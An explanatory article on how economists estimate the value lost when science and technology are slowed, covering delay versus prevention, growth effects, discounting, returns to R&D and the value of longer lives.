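# Estimating the value lost when scientific and technological progress is slowed

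## What slowing progress means and how its cost is measured

Scientific and technological progress raises incomes, treats diseases and lengthens lives. A law, funding cut or safety rule that slows progress delays or prevents some of these benefits, and economists have several ways to estimate the value lost. All of them compare the world with the slowdown to a counterfactual world without it. The estimates matter for small decisions, such as how long a regulator should test a new medicine, and for much larger ones, such as whether governments should restrict whole areas of technology to prevent a catastrophe, perhaps using advanced AI to enforce the restrictions.

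Suppose that a new treatment saves 100,000 lives a year and that a restriction delays it by five years. A first estimate of the loss is 500,000 lives. This estimate assumes that hospitals would have used the treatment everywhere from the first day, and that no rival treatment would have saved some of the same patients. It also counts all deaths equally, although a patient of 30 may gain fifty years and a patient of 85 only two. If the extra years of testing uncovered a side effect that would have killed 20,000 people, the net loss is 480,000 lives. Anyone comparing the loss with a financial benefit also has to give it a monetary value and decide whether a life saved in twenty years counts for as much as one saved now.

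### What a restriction can do to a discovery

A restriction can delay a discovery, prevent it for good, move it to another country or field, or change which discoveries researchers make. One ban may have all of these effects at once, and the value lost is very different for each.

With pure delay, patients lose the first five years of benefit and nothing after that. This lost welfare is the cost of delay. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, apply the same idea to a whole economy. They imagine that all investment in innovation stops for one year, then resumes with exactly the same projects. The economy reaches every later level of productivity one year late.

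If the restriction permanently prevents the treatment, 100,000 lives are lost each year until an equally good substitute appears. If that takes thirty years, the total is 3 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on when the analyst assumes the substitute will arrive, which is usually a guess. The difference between delaying and preventing an invention also matters when the invention is harmful. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that slower science might only delay new biological weapons, or might prevent their use entirely if defences arrive first.

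When a discovery moves to another country or field, a foreign laboratory may produce the same treatment on the same date, or agricultural researchers may develop a method that medical researchers are banned from pursuing. Patients then lose little, while the restricting country loses jobs, profits and expertise. The analyst must therefore choose whose losses count. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public projects, defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. Under that definition, a British ban that delayed a medicine for a tropical disease would count as causing almost no loss.

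Researchers who cannot work on one thing work on another. If a restriction blocks a treatment that would have saved 100,000 lives a year, but the researchers develop a different one that saves 60,000, the net loss is 40,000 lives a year. Policies of differential technology development aim for this kind of shift by slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them.

### A lower level of income and a lower growth rate

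For a whole economy, the most important distinction is between a one-off loss and a slower rate of growth. An economy with an income of 100 that grows at 2% a year could lose a single year of growth and then continue at 2%, or its growth could fall permanently to 1.5%.

| Years from now | Steady 2% growth | One year of growth lost | Growth of 1.5% for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 121.9 | 119.5 | 116.1 |
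| 50 | 269.2 | 263.9 | 210.5 |
| 100 | 724.5 | 710.3 | 443.2 |

The lost year leaves income about 2% below its old path permanently. The cut in growth leaves income about 2% lower after four years, 22% lower after fifty and 39% lower after a hundred, and the gap keeps widening.

In Clancy's analysis, a one-year pause in science lowers growth for one year, after a long lag. Growth then recovers, but incomes stay 0.25% lower in every later year than they would have been without the pause. This loss is much smaller than a full year's growth because Clancy assumes that some growth continues without new science.

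Economists disagree about which kind of loss a lasting cut in research would cause. In early models of research-driven growth, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so removing a quarter of them would permanently lower growth from 2% to 1.5%. These models imply that permanent changes in policy produce permanent changes in growth. Charles Jones tested this in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), found no large persistent changes in US growth rates, and concluded that the data reject the models.

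In later models each advance makes the next one harder to find. Long-run growth then depends on how fast research effort grows, and not on how large it is. Jones and Summers write the relation as

g = [σ / (1 − θ)] × n

where g is productivity growth and n is the yearly growth of research effort. The term σ measures how strongly extra researchers raise the output of ideas at a given time, and θ measures how far existing knowledge helps or hinders new discovery. On their US figures, g is 1.8% and n is 2%, so the ratio in brackets is 0.9. If a government permanently removed a quarter of all researchers and let the rest grow in number as before, productivity would settle at 0.75 to the power 0.9, or about 77% of its former path. Growth would return to 1.8% after a long transition. A loss of level can thus be as large as the damage from fifty years of slower growth, although at some point it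 stops widening.

### The units

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces in a year. Jones and Summers use it because it adds up gains and losses across all firms and industries, including spillovers (the effects of research on people who did not pay for it). But they note that GDP per person accounts poorly for illness and death.

Economists often price lives with the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. Health services more often count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health and a year in poor health counts for less.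 NICE, the body that decides which medicines England's health service should fund, has applied a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026.

The choice between these units can affect the estimate more than anything else. At $14.2 million a life, the delay cost $7.1 trillion for the 500,000 patients. If each of them would have gained ten years in full health, the loss is 5 million QALYs, worth £125 billion to £175 billion at NICE's threshold, which is dozens of times less. The American figure reflects what people would give up for their own safety, while the British one reflects what a tax-funded service is prepared to spend.

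Consumer surplus is the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it. If a patient would have paid £1,000 for a medicine that costs £50, the surplus is £950, and only the £50 enters GDP.

Officials sometimes leave a unit out of the calculation. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that, in January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency was abandoning its practice of calculating the economic benefits to health when it sets limits on air pollution. The agency's calculation therefore omits lives that are still at stake.

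A single measure of welfare can also combine income and health. A common assumption is that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a 10% raise does the same good whatever a person earned before. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, uses this assumption in its own calculations. Clancy values a year of healthy life today at 2 units on that logarithmic scale. At that rate, the lost year of growth in the table is equivalent to each person losing about four days of healthy life per year. The permanent cut in growth to 1.5% is equivalent to losing about 45 days per year by the fiftieth year.

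### Discounting

Most estimates count later benefits for less than earlier ones. The yearly rate at which they do so is the discount rate, and the present value of a benefit B that arrives in t years is

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate. A benefit of £1 million in fifty years has a present value of £608,000 at 1%, £228,000 at 3% and £87,000 at 5%. This is separate from inflation, which analysts remove first.

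The discount rate matters little for short delays, but for permanent losses it can determine whether the total is finite. At 3%, counting each year's lives at the end of the year, the loss from the five-year delay of the treatment falls from 500,000 lives to 458,000, and the loss from the thirty-year absence falls from 3 million to 1.96 million. A permanent loss of 2% of income grows as income grows. If income is £100 and grows at 2% a year, the present value of the loss is about £67 at a discount rate of 5% and £200 at 3%. At 1% the sum has no limit, because the loss grows faster than discounting shrinks it.

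Governments build the discount rate from several parts. In HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), the British rate was the sum of 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of unforeseen catastrophe and 2% for expected growth in consumption. Growth is included because an extra pound means less to people who are richer. Philosophers dispute whether impatience is a reason to give future generations less weight. The growth estimate can also be challenged on the facts. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended cutting it from 2% to 1.5%, and the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. The government adopted the 3% rate in November (University of York, 2026).

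The United States has moved the other way, toward higher discount rates. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, federal guidance set a single rate of 2% in 2023, but the Trump administration has returned to the 2003 guidance, which uses 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, says the new guidance was withdrawn in January 2025. A benefit fifty years away is worth about eleven times as much today at 2% as at 7%.

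HM Treasury's guidance set a lower discount rate of 1.5% for health, since an extra year of life does not lose value as people grow richer. At that rate, a QALY gained in thirty years counted for 64% as much as one gained today, while a pound discounted at 3.5% counted for 36%. Freeman and Groom would instead convert health into money, let its monetary value rise over time and discount it like everything else. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, one participant objects that people cannot save or trade health as they can money, so choosing between five QALYs now and five later hardly makes sense.

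Two of Freeman and Groom's recommendations matter for restrictions on technology. For projects that pay off most when society is in deep trouble, such as pandemic preparation, they propose a starting discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. A restriction that prevents catastrophe could qualify for the lower rate, while the ordinary growth it gives up would be discounted at the higher one. On their full schedule, in which rates decline after thirty years, a benefit of £1 million in year fifty is worth £524,000 today starting from the lower rate and £251,000 starting from the higher. They also advise against relying on standard rates for the very largest projects, and recommend an explicit analysis of welfare. A restriction that changed national growth would surely belong in this category, because the discount rate itself depends partly on growth.

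### What counts as a suppression regime

A suppression regime is a lasting system of enforcement that blocks or slows research or technology to prevent catastrophe. Ordinary safety tests for medicines and cuts to research budgets do not count. Regimes differ in breadth, duration and reversibility, and an estimate of the value lost means little until all three are specified.

A slowdown can cover anything from a single laboratory technique to all of science. A narrow one seems to sacrifice little, but it may not stay narrow. In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that only ending all technological progress would suppress the dangerous parts in the long run. Clancy doubts that this settles the matter today, because even a few years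 of steering research towards protection could be valuable if AI is about to transform society.

The longer progress is slowed, the larger the loss. If an economy would otherwise grow at 2% a year, a complete halt to growth leaves income 18% below what it would have been after ten years and 45% below after thirty. Any real regime would presumably stop only part of that growth.

Reversibility concerns whether the regime can end and what happens if it does. The one-year pause that Jones and Summers imagine is fully reversible, since researchers resume the same projects where they left them. If research teams have broken up and students have trained for other work, the loss continues after the ban ends. The loss can also shrink afterwards if neighbouring fields have kept advancing and researchers catch up quickly. If nobody can lift the regime, even once the feared danger proves small, it permanently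 prevents progress instead of delaying it.

### Why the average return can mislead

The social return on research is its total benefit to everyone, compared with its cost. Jones and Summers estimate the average return by comparing all economic gains from innovation with all spending on it, including spending on failures. Even on very conservative assumptions, they put it at $4 or more per dollar spent. Their method avoids a fault of older case studies, which tended to pick successful technologies. But a suppression regime would stop particular projects, whose returns may differ from the average.

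Suppose society funds 100 projects at £1 million each. Five yield £100 million each and the other 95 yield nothing, so the average return is £5 per £1. A ban on ten projects chosen at random costs £50 million in expected benefits. If the ten include three of the successes, the ban costs £300 million in benefits. If all ten would have failed, it costs nothing and saves £10 million.

Jones and Summers argue for using the average anyway because nobody can tell beforehand which projects will succeed. They cite a study of a venture capital firm whose partners' first scores for proposals predicted almost nothing about later returns. Basic research is even harder to judge. General relativity, for example, turned out to be essential to satellite navigation, and work on heat-loving bacteria in Yellowstone led to the gene-copying methods behind the biotechnology industry. Clancy likewise assumes that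 the average value of science today is close to the value of additional science.

That reasoning works for a general cut or expansion. But a regime selects research because it looks dangerous, so the cost depends on whether dangerous research is also unusually valuable. It may well be when the danger comes from a powerful general method with many uses. Banning a weapon with no civilian use would cost far less than an estimate based on the average. Researchers whose projects are banned also move to other work. If their old projects returned £5 per £1 and their next-best projects return £4, society loses £1 for each £1 of research displaced.

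## The average return on research

The average return on research is the natural starting point for estimating the loss if a restriction slows research in general. Jones and Summers calculate this return for the United States from the growth rate, the share of GDP spent on research and development (R&D), and a discount rate. They find about $13 of benefit for each dollar spent, or $4 to $5 on cautious assumptions. Studies of government research that use quite different methods find similar returns.

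### One year without research

Take an economy with an income of $100 that spends 2.7% of it on R&D. Jones and Summers begin by assuming that research produces all of its growth, which is 1.8% a year. If research stops for one year, the economy saves $2.70. It also misses a year of growth, so its income is $1.80 lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss of $1.80 a year forever has a present value of 1.80 / 0.05 = $36. The benefit of the year's research was therefore 36 / 2.70, or 13.3 times its cost. In general,

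benefit-cost ratio = (g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the growth rate, r is the discount rate and x / y is the share of GDP spent on research.

In fact, the yearly loss grows with income, but every later research budget is also spent a year later, so the saving grows in the same proportion. Counting this growth raises the loss to $56.25 and the saving to $4.22, so the ratio is still 13.3. The ratio is the same if research stops forever and income stays at $100. The economy then loses $1,125 in present value, about eleven years' income, and saves $84.

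The ratio of benefits to costs is 33.3 at a discount rate of 2% and 9.5 at 7%. Benefits equal costs only at a rate of 67%, which is the yearly return society earns on its research spending.

### Adjusting the baseline

Jones and Summers then change their assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3 |
| Benefits begin after 6.5 years | 9.6 |
| Benefits begin after 20 years | 4.9 |
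| Research gets credit for two thirds of growth, capital for the rest | 8.9 |
| Costs include businesses' net investment | 5.3 |
| Costs include all growth in capital per person | 4.0 |
| Half of growth needs no investment | 6.7 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year | 18.1 |
| Benefits include longer lives | 15.8 to 31.9 |
| G7 countries instead of the United States | 17.6 |
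| OECD countries instead of the United States | 31.8 |

Delays reduce the ratio because later benefits count for less. Companies usually bring a new product to market within a few years, but academic research can take about 20 years to raise productivity in the industries that use it. The average delay, weighted by spending, is about 6.5 years.

Capital investment makes the largest difference. A better microprocessor is useful only once manufacturers have built it into machines, so the cost of the machines arguably belongs with the cost of the research. Adding net investment by US businesses, which averages 4% of GDP, raises total costs to 6.7% of GDP and lowers the ratio to 5.3. A broader measure includes all the investment needed for capital per person to grow as fast as income, which is 6.3% of GDP, and lowers the ratio to 4.0.

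This correction changes the estimated cost of a restriction less than it seems to, because it spreads the same gain over more spending. If research and the investment that goes with it both stop, the economy in the example saves $9 instead of $2.70 but still loses the $36 gain, so the net loss falls only from $33.30 to $27.

Workers also become more productive through practice, which economists call learning by doing. Aircraft factories, for example, become more efficient as they build more of the same model. Jones and Summers treat most of this as a delayed benefit of research, because someone first had to design the aircraft. But some improvements seem to be free. A Swedish ironworks at Horndal grew more productive without any formal investment. If half of all growth came about this way, every ratio would halve.

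The other corrections raise the ratio. If official figures overstate inflation, often because they miss improvements in the quality of goods, they understate real growth. GDP also leaves out most of the value of longer lives, and Jones and Summers call their allowance for this "especially speculative".

The ratios for the G7 and the OECD are higher because those countries spend less on research and, on the figures used, have grown faster since 2000. The OECD growth rate of 3.5% per person a year looks too high to be growth after inflation, so the OECD ratio deserves little weight. The point about international spillovers is still sound, because some American growth comes from foreign research and would continue if only the United States stopped doing research. Other countries would lose some of the benefits of American research.

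The cautious figures of $4 and $5 come from the corrections for capital and for a 20-year delay, each applied alone. The $4 figure is not a minimum, because combining corrections can give less. If both the benefits and the capital spending begin 6.5 years after the research, the ratio of 4.0 falls to about 3.6. If half of growth also occurs without research spending, it falls to 1.8. Correcting the 3.6 for overstated inflation instead raises it to 4.9.

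### Evidence from companies and government budgets

This calculation attributes growth to research without showing that research caused it. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy calls it a compelling thought experiment but notes that it lumps all R&D together and that its results need to be checked against data.

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators in US business outside farming captured about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and their share then shrinks. For every dollar they keep, other people gain about $44, mostly as consumers. The profits that companies lose under a ban are therefore a very poor guide to what society loses.

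Studies of individual companies find a smaller gap between private and social returns. Jones and Summers describe one by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013), who used changes in federal and state tax breaks that made research cheaper for some companies than for others. The companies earned 21% a year on their extra research, while the return to society was 55%, after subtracting sales that the companies took from rivals. But studies of this kind count only spillovers to companies with related technologies or products, so they miss most of the benefits to distant industries. They also leave out university research.

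The same review also includes a study of basic research by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Danielle Li, who found that an extra $10 million from the US National Institutes of Health led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. Half of these patents were for diseases other than the ones the money was meant for. Restricting research in one field of medicine could therefore slow progress in several others.

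Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, measured the effect of government research on the whole US economy. They searched the budgets of five agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health, from 1948 to 2021 for large changes in research funding that Congress had not made in response to the state of the economy. They then followed productivity for up to 15 years. When government research capital (the accumulated value of past research) rose by 1% because of civilian funding, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%.

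Part of that gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same years. Excluding that part, the gain was about 0.11%. Government research capital is worth about 6% of GDP, so increasing it by 1% costs 0.06% of GDP. The increase raises output by 0.11% of GDP a year, an annual return of roughly 180%.

The December 2025 version of *The Returns to Government R&D* estimates the return on civilian research at 140% to 210%, with a preferred figure of 171%. An earlier version gave 150% to 300%. To compare the preferred figure with other estimates, Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that research loses 16% of its value each year and that the government keeps replacing what is lost. At a discount rate of 7%, each dollar then yields 1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16) = $7.43. The Jones and Summers baseline gives $9.50 at the same discount rate.

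Fieldhouse and Mertens cite two other estimates from 2025 that are very close to theirs. The Congressional Budget Office calculated $7.60 per dollar of civilian research, and Gazzani and colleagues found about $8 over 20 years. All three estimates concern public spending in the United States, so their agreement is little evidence of the return on private research. Fieldhouse and Mertens's result depends heavily on the early Cold War and the space race, and it becomes only marginally significant when they leave out the late 1950s and early 1960s.

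They could not establish whether defence research had a positive effect on productivity. Secrecy may keep useful knowledge from spreading, and most of the money goes to developing weapons. In a later paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) calculated the return on defence research that would make the other estimates consistent. If research overall returns 67%, private research 55% and civilian government research 171%, defence research must return just under 10%. This is a weak test, since they chose the defence figure to make the total come out right. Even so, it suggests that cutting a dollar from civilian government research could lose many times as much value as cutting a dollar from defence research.

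### How much growth comes from research

The baseline attributes all growth to research, which almost certainly overstates its contribution. In *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, a report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson (2022) puts research's share at only 40%. He first excludes a quarter of growth, because some growth comes from people moving into jobs that better suit their talents. He then attributes 55% of the rest to R&D, because European companies report that R&D makes up 55% of their innovation spending. Using a 40% share in the baseline lowers the ratio from 13.3 to 5.3.

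Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute about a fifth of US productivity growth since the Second World War to civilian government research. That is compatible with Davidson's figure of 40% for all research, but it would leave only the other fifth for private and defence research, which make up most research spending.

How much growth a restriction on research would prevent depends on which sources of growth would continue without research. Employers could still hire people they once excluded. Learning by doing would continue for a while but run out as workers mastered the existing machines, so Davidson credits its contribution to research. A short pause would therefore leave much of growth intact, while a long one would also weaken sources that at first seem independent of research.

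Davidson also estimates that spending $110 on research does as much for welfare as raising one person's income by 10% for a year. Giving the $110 to someone who lives on $500 a year raises their income by 22%. So research can return many dollars for each dollar spent and still do less good than giving cash to very poor people. His estimate leaves out the harm research can do, which he says could outweigh the benefits for some kinds of research.

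### The last dollar and the average dollar

Most restrictions remove only part of research, so the return on the last dollar spent (the marginal return) matters more than the average. The two differ if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Using the growth model from the previous section, with σ for the effect of extra researchers and θ for the effect of existing knowledge, Jones and Summers show that

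marginal return = average return × σ / [1 + (σ − θ)(g / r)]

Nobody has measured σ and θ separately with any confidence, but past growth limits the possible combinations. If existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders discovery (θ = 0), σ is 0.9 and the last dollar returns $9.0 instead of $13.3. Across the range Jones and Summers consider, it returns between $3.7 and $11.4.

The uncertainty about σ matters even more for larger cuts. Halving the number of researchers reduces the year's new ideas by 46% if σ is 0.9, but by only 15% if σ is 0.23, the lowest value considered. If duplication is that common, a regime could cut much of its research and lose only a modest share of new ideas, and most of the loss would come from the final cuts.

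The studies of budgets and tax breaks suggest that duplication is not so severe. They measure what happens when research spending rises or falls somewhat, so the high returns they find already apply to marginal dollars.

### Whether a lost year is made up

Jones and Summers treat the lost year as lost for good. It may be partly recoverable if ideas become harder to find, because a pause leaves the easier discoveries for later researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in several industries and found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), they calculated in an earlier version that research effort across the economy has to double every 13 years to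 keep growth constant.

If a field that has had 100 years of researchers' work misses one more, it falls about 1% behind. Once it has had 1,000 years of work, the missing year leaves it only 0.1% behind. Davidson uses this reasoning to show that the benefit of one extra year of research fades over time, and the harm from a pause fades in the same way. In his model, the gap shrinks each year by the growth rate of the research workforce multiplied by a factor that accounts for duplicated work. With 3% growth and a factor of 0.75, the gap shrinks by 2.25% a year and halves in about 31 years.

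Jones and Summers find no such recovery because in their thought experiment all later research also happens a year late. Davidson assumes that the pause doesn't change the amount of research done in each later year. His assumption seems more realistic for a short pause, since the number of scientists in 2050 will depend mostly on population and funding then. The table shows the present value of one lost year of growth for an economy that has an income of $100 and grows at 1.8% a year.

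| Discount rate | Lost for good | Gap closes by 2.25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $56 | $33 |
| 3% | $150 | $52 |
| 2% | $900 | $73 |

Recovery therefore matters most to people who give the future nearly as much weight as the present. At a discount rate of 2%, recovery removes more than 90% of the loss. But it depends on research returning to its old scale, so the gap does not close if a suppression regime holds research down permanently. The gap would also close more slowly if the research workforce stopped growing, because each halving of the gap would take about twice as long as the one before.

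The evidence from government budgets does not settle how long gains last. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated what would happen if Congress fully funded the research programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law meant to strengthen the American semiconductor industry. The value of old knowledge is very hard to measure, so they had to assume how quickly research loses its value. If it loses 16% a year, the gain in productivity would peak at 0.19% in 2028 and fall to about 0.05% by 15 years after the law passed. If it keeps its value, the gain would build slowly to about 0.06% and stay there.

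Economists also dispute whether ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US companies over 45 years. Companies now obtain more patents for a given amount of research than they used to, and the link between a company's patents and its productivity has stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents do not explain has declined. If Fort and colleagues are right, a year's pause leaves fewer easy discoveries to catch up on, so the loss is closer to permanent. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and a typical patent may represent a smaller advance than it once did.

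Davidson also considers a future technology that greatly speeds up research, such as AI systems that do research independently. If it arrives on the same date with or without the pause, the lost year matters less, because the faster research soon does the work that was missed. If the pause delays the technology, the faster growth also starts later, and the loss could be many times larger than in his main estimate.

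## What longer lives are worth

Jones and Summers made only a rough allowance for longer lives, whose value GDP mostly leaves out. Other economists have valued longer lives directly, based on what people will pay for a better chance of survival. They find that rising life expectancy in the twentieth century was worth about as much to Americans as all other economic growth. Medicine seems to account for about half of the recent gains, and the rising cost of care has offset much of their value.

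### The value of a year of life

Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, start from the value of a statistical life, which economists often infer from the extra wages that people want for dangerous jobs. They take $6.3 million as the average for Americans aged 25 to 55, then spread this sum over the years a person can still expect to live:

V(a) = sum over all later ages t of v(t) × S(t) / (1 + r)^(t − a)

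V(a) is the value of remaining life at age a, v(t) is the value of a year lived at age t, and r is the interest rate. S(t), the survival curve, is the chance of surviving from age a to age t.

A year of life is worth more than a year's income, because people also value their free time and get more from their spending than it costs them. For example, a man of 50 might earn $60,000 for 2,000 hours of work and have 2,000 hours free. At his wage of $30 an hour, the free time is worth another $60,000. Murphy and Topel estimate that he gets an additional $2.11 of consumer surplus for each of these 120,000 dollars, so the year is worth about $373,000.

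The surplus is the weakest part of the calculation. It depends on how well extra spending in other years could make up for losing this one, and on how poor the man would have to be before he would rather be dead. Murphy and Topel assume that his living standard would have to fall by 90%, and they know of no formal evidence on this. Other assumptions they consider put the year's value anywhere from $169,000 to $731,000. The choice of assumption has less effect on their results than this range suggests, because they fit the values of all the years to the total of $6.3 million. On their final figures, a year is worth most at around 50 and less than half as much by 80, when health has declined. Remaining life is worth about $7 million at 30, $5 million at 50 and $2 million at 70.

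Murphy and Topel value a medical advance by how much it raises the survival curve. They multiply the extra chance of being alive at each age by the value of a year of life at that age, then discount the results and add them up.

### Why one cure makes another more valuable

Suppose a woman of 60 values each year of life at $200,000. She has a 30% risk of dying of heart disease at 70. If she survives, she has a 30% risk of dying of cancer at 80, and otherwise she lives to 90. She can expect 10 years in her sixties, 7 in her seventies and 4.9 in her eighties, or 21.9 in all.

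| Cures available | Expected years after 60 | Years gained | Value of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | – | – |
| Cancer only | 24.0 | 2.1 | $420,000 |
| Heart disease only | 27.0 | 5.1 | $1,020,000 |
| Both | 30.0 | 8.1 | $1,620,000 |

The cancer cure is worth $420,000 to her while heart disease remains a threat, but $600,000 once doctors can cure heart disease too, because she is then certain to reach 80. A ban on heart research would therefore make cancer research less valuable. Discounting lowers all these figures. At 3% a year, the cancer cure alone is worth about $198,000, since its benefits begin in twenty years.

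Murphy and Topel calculate that the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further progress by 18%, partly because more people were alive to benefit. Progress against a disease is worth most to people approaching the age at which it usually occurs, so the aging of a large generation makes research on the diseases of old age more valuable.

### The gains of the twentieth century

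American life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years during the 20th century. In 1900, nearly 18% of boys died before their first birthday. At the death rates of 2000, it would take 62 years for the same share of males to die. Murphy and Topel estimate that these gains were worth over $1.2 million to the average American alive in 2000.

A man of 30 could expect to live another 34.9 years in 1900 and another 46.2 in 2000. Murphy and Topel value the difference at about $1 million. If they are right, a 30-year-old man in 2000 would find it hard to choose between keeping his life expectancy and taking $1 million with the life expectancy of 1900.

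The gains in longevity between 1970 and 2000 were worth $95 trillion, or about $3.2 trillion a year, which is about half of annual GDP. Half of the gains' value came from progress against heart disease, and about a third of the total goes to people born after 2000.

Nordhaus (2002), in *The Health of Nations*, reached a similar conclusion using a value of only $3 million per life, in 1990 prices. Between 1975 and 1995, yearly deaths fell by 2,249 per million people. At $2.66 million per life, which reflects the lower average incomes of the period, the improvement was worth $5,980 per person per year. That was 40% of average consumption, or about 2% for each of the twenty years, and consumption also grew by 2% a year. From 1900 to 1995, Nordhaus estimated, the health gains were worth 2.2% to 3.0% of consumption a year, while consumption grew by about 2.1% a year.

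Nordhaus's 2% of consumption and Murphy and Topel's half of GDP are compatible because they measure different things. Nordhaus counts how much better each year is than the year before, while Murphy and Topel add up the value of that improvement over all later years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a permanent gain of 2% of consumption has a present value of 57% of a year's consumption.

Nordhaus also asked people to choose between the health of 1948 with the living standards of 1998, and the health of 1998 with the living standards of 1948. Most either chose the health of 1998 or found the choice very difficult. The poll was informal, so it shows only that the estimate is not absurd.

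GDP can give the wrong impression of when progress slowed. In the 1960s GDP per person grew quickly, but Murphy and Topel value that decade's health gains at about $2,400 per person per year, the lowest of any decade that century. In the 1970s economic growth slowed, but the value of the health gains rose to about $12,800.

### How much of the gain came from research

These totals include the effects of higher incomes, cleaner water and healthier habits. Nordhaus warned that nobody could yet attribute the totals to particular investments. Later studies have estimated the share due to medicine, though only for recent decades.

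Cutler, Rosen and Vijan (2006), in *The Value of Medical Spending in the United States, 1960–2000*, assume that medical care produced half of the seven years of life expectancy that Americans gained in that period. Fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease account for 70% of the gain and fewer infant deaths for 19%, and earlier research attributes at least half of each decline to medicine. As a check, Cutler and colleagues estimated that less smoking and fewer accidents, suicides and homicides together account for 21% of the gain. This is consistent with a medical share of 50% but does not establish it, because better diets or cleaner air could explain part of the rest.

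In *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care To US Life Expectancy Changes*, Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020) break down the 3.3-year rise in US life expectancy between 1990 and 2015 by cause of death. They attribute 44% of the increase to public health, 35% to drugs and 13% to other medical care, while other or unknown factors reduced it by 7%. These shares add up to a net 85% because the study covers only the twelve causes of death that changed life expectancy most. Drugs and other medical care together account for 48% of the increase, or about 1.6 years.

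The shares credited to drugs and public health differ greatly between causes of death. Drugs account for 52% of the fall in deaths from heart disease, mainly by treating high blood pressure and cholesterol. Buxbaum and colleagues credit public health with 81% of the improvement for lung cancer, because fewer people smoked, and 90% for road accidents, where public health includes safer vehicles. Some of these estimates rest on good statistical models and others on the researchers' judgement.

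Medicine's share differs from the share due to research. Some medical gains come from wider use of existing treatments. For example, the proportion of lung cancer patients who received chemotherapy rose from 28% to 40% between 1990 and 2015. But much of public health also depends on research. People smoked less partly because scientists had shown that smoking kills, and cities had a reason to clean their water because of the germ theory of disease. Doctors could still expand the use of existing treatments during a short ban on medical research, so a share of one half probably overstates the immediate loss, though it may be too low for a lasting restriction on all science.

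Neither study supports applying this share to the whole century. More than 80% of the century's gain for newborns, measured by value, came before 1950, when progress was largely a fall in deaths among infants and children.

### Subtracting the cost of care

New treatments also cost money to use. American health spending rose from 11.3% of consumption in 1970 to 19.6% in 2000. Murphy and Topel calculate that the increase, continued into the future, has a present value of about $35 trillion. This equals 36% of the $95 trillion gain from longer lives and leaves a net gain of about $61 trillion.

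This comparison sets all the gains against medical costs alone. If medicine produced only half of the gains, its benefits come to about $48 trillion and the net gain falls to $13 trillion, or about $430 billion for each year of progress. A one-year pause in medical progress that nobody ever made up would then have cost $430 billion rather than the headline $3.2 trillion.

The average also hides large differences by age. Cutler and colleagues divided the increase in spending by the years of life that medicine added. From 1960 to 2000, each added year cost $19,900 over a newborn's lifetime and $84,700 for people aged 65. For the older group, the cost had reached $145,000 by the 1990s. These costs double if medicine produced only a quarter of the gain in life expectancy, rather than the assumed half. Common values for a year of life range from about $50,000 to more than $200,000, so whether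 the extra care for older people in the 1990s was worth its cost depends on the value used. Murphy and Topel find a net loss for women over 65 between 1970 and 2000.

However, both studies count all medical spending as a cost but only longer life as a benefit. Much of the money goes to care that relieves pain or helps people walk and see. Murphy and Topel estimate very roughly that better quality of life since 1970 was worth about twice as much as longer life. If that is even close to right, the net gain from medicine is far above $13 trillion.

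### What future progress could be worth

Murphy and Topel estimate that a permanent 1% fall in American cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, and a complete cure about $50 trillion. Spending another $100 billion on research and treatment would therefore break even if it had a one-in-five chance of achieving the 1% fall and otherwise did nothing. The two estimates leave out the cost of developing and using the new treatments, and any benefit to other countries.

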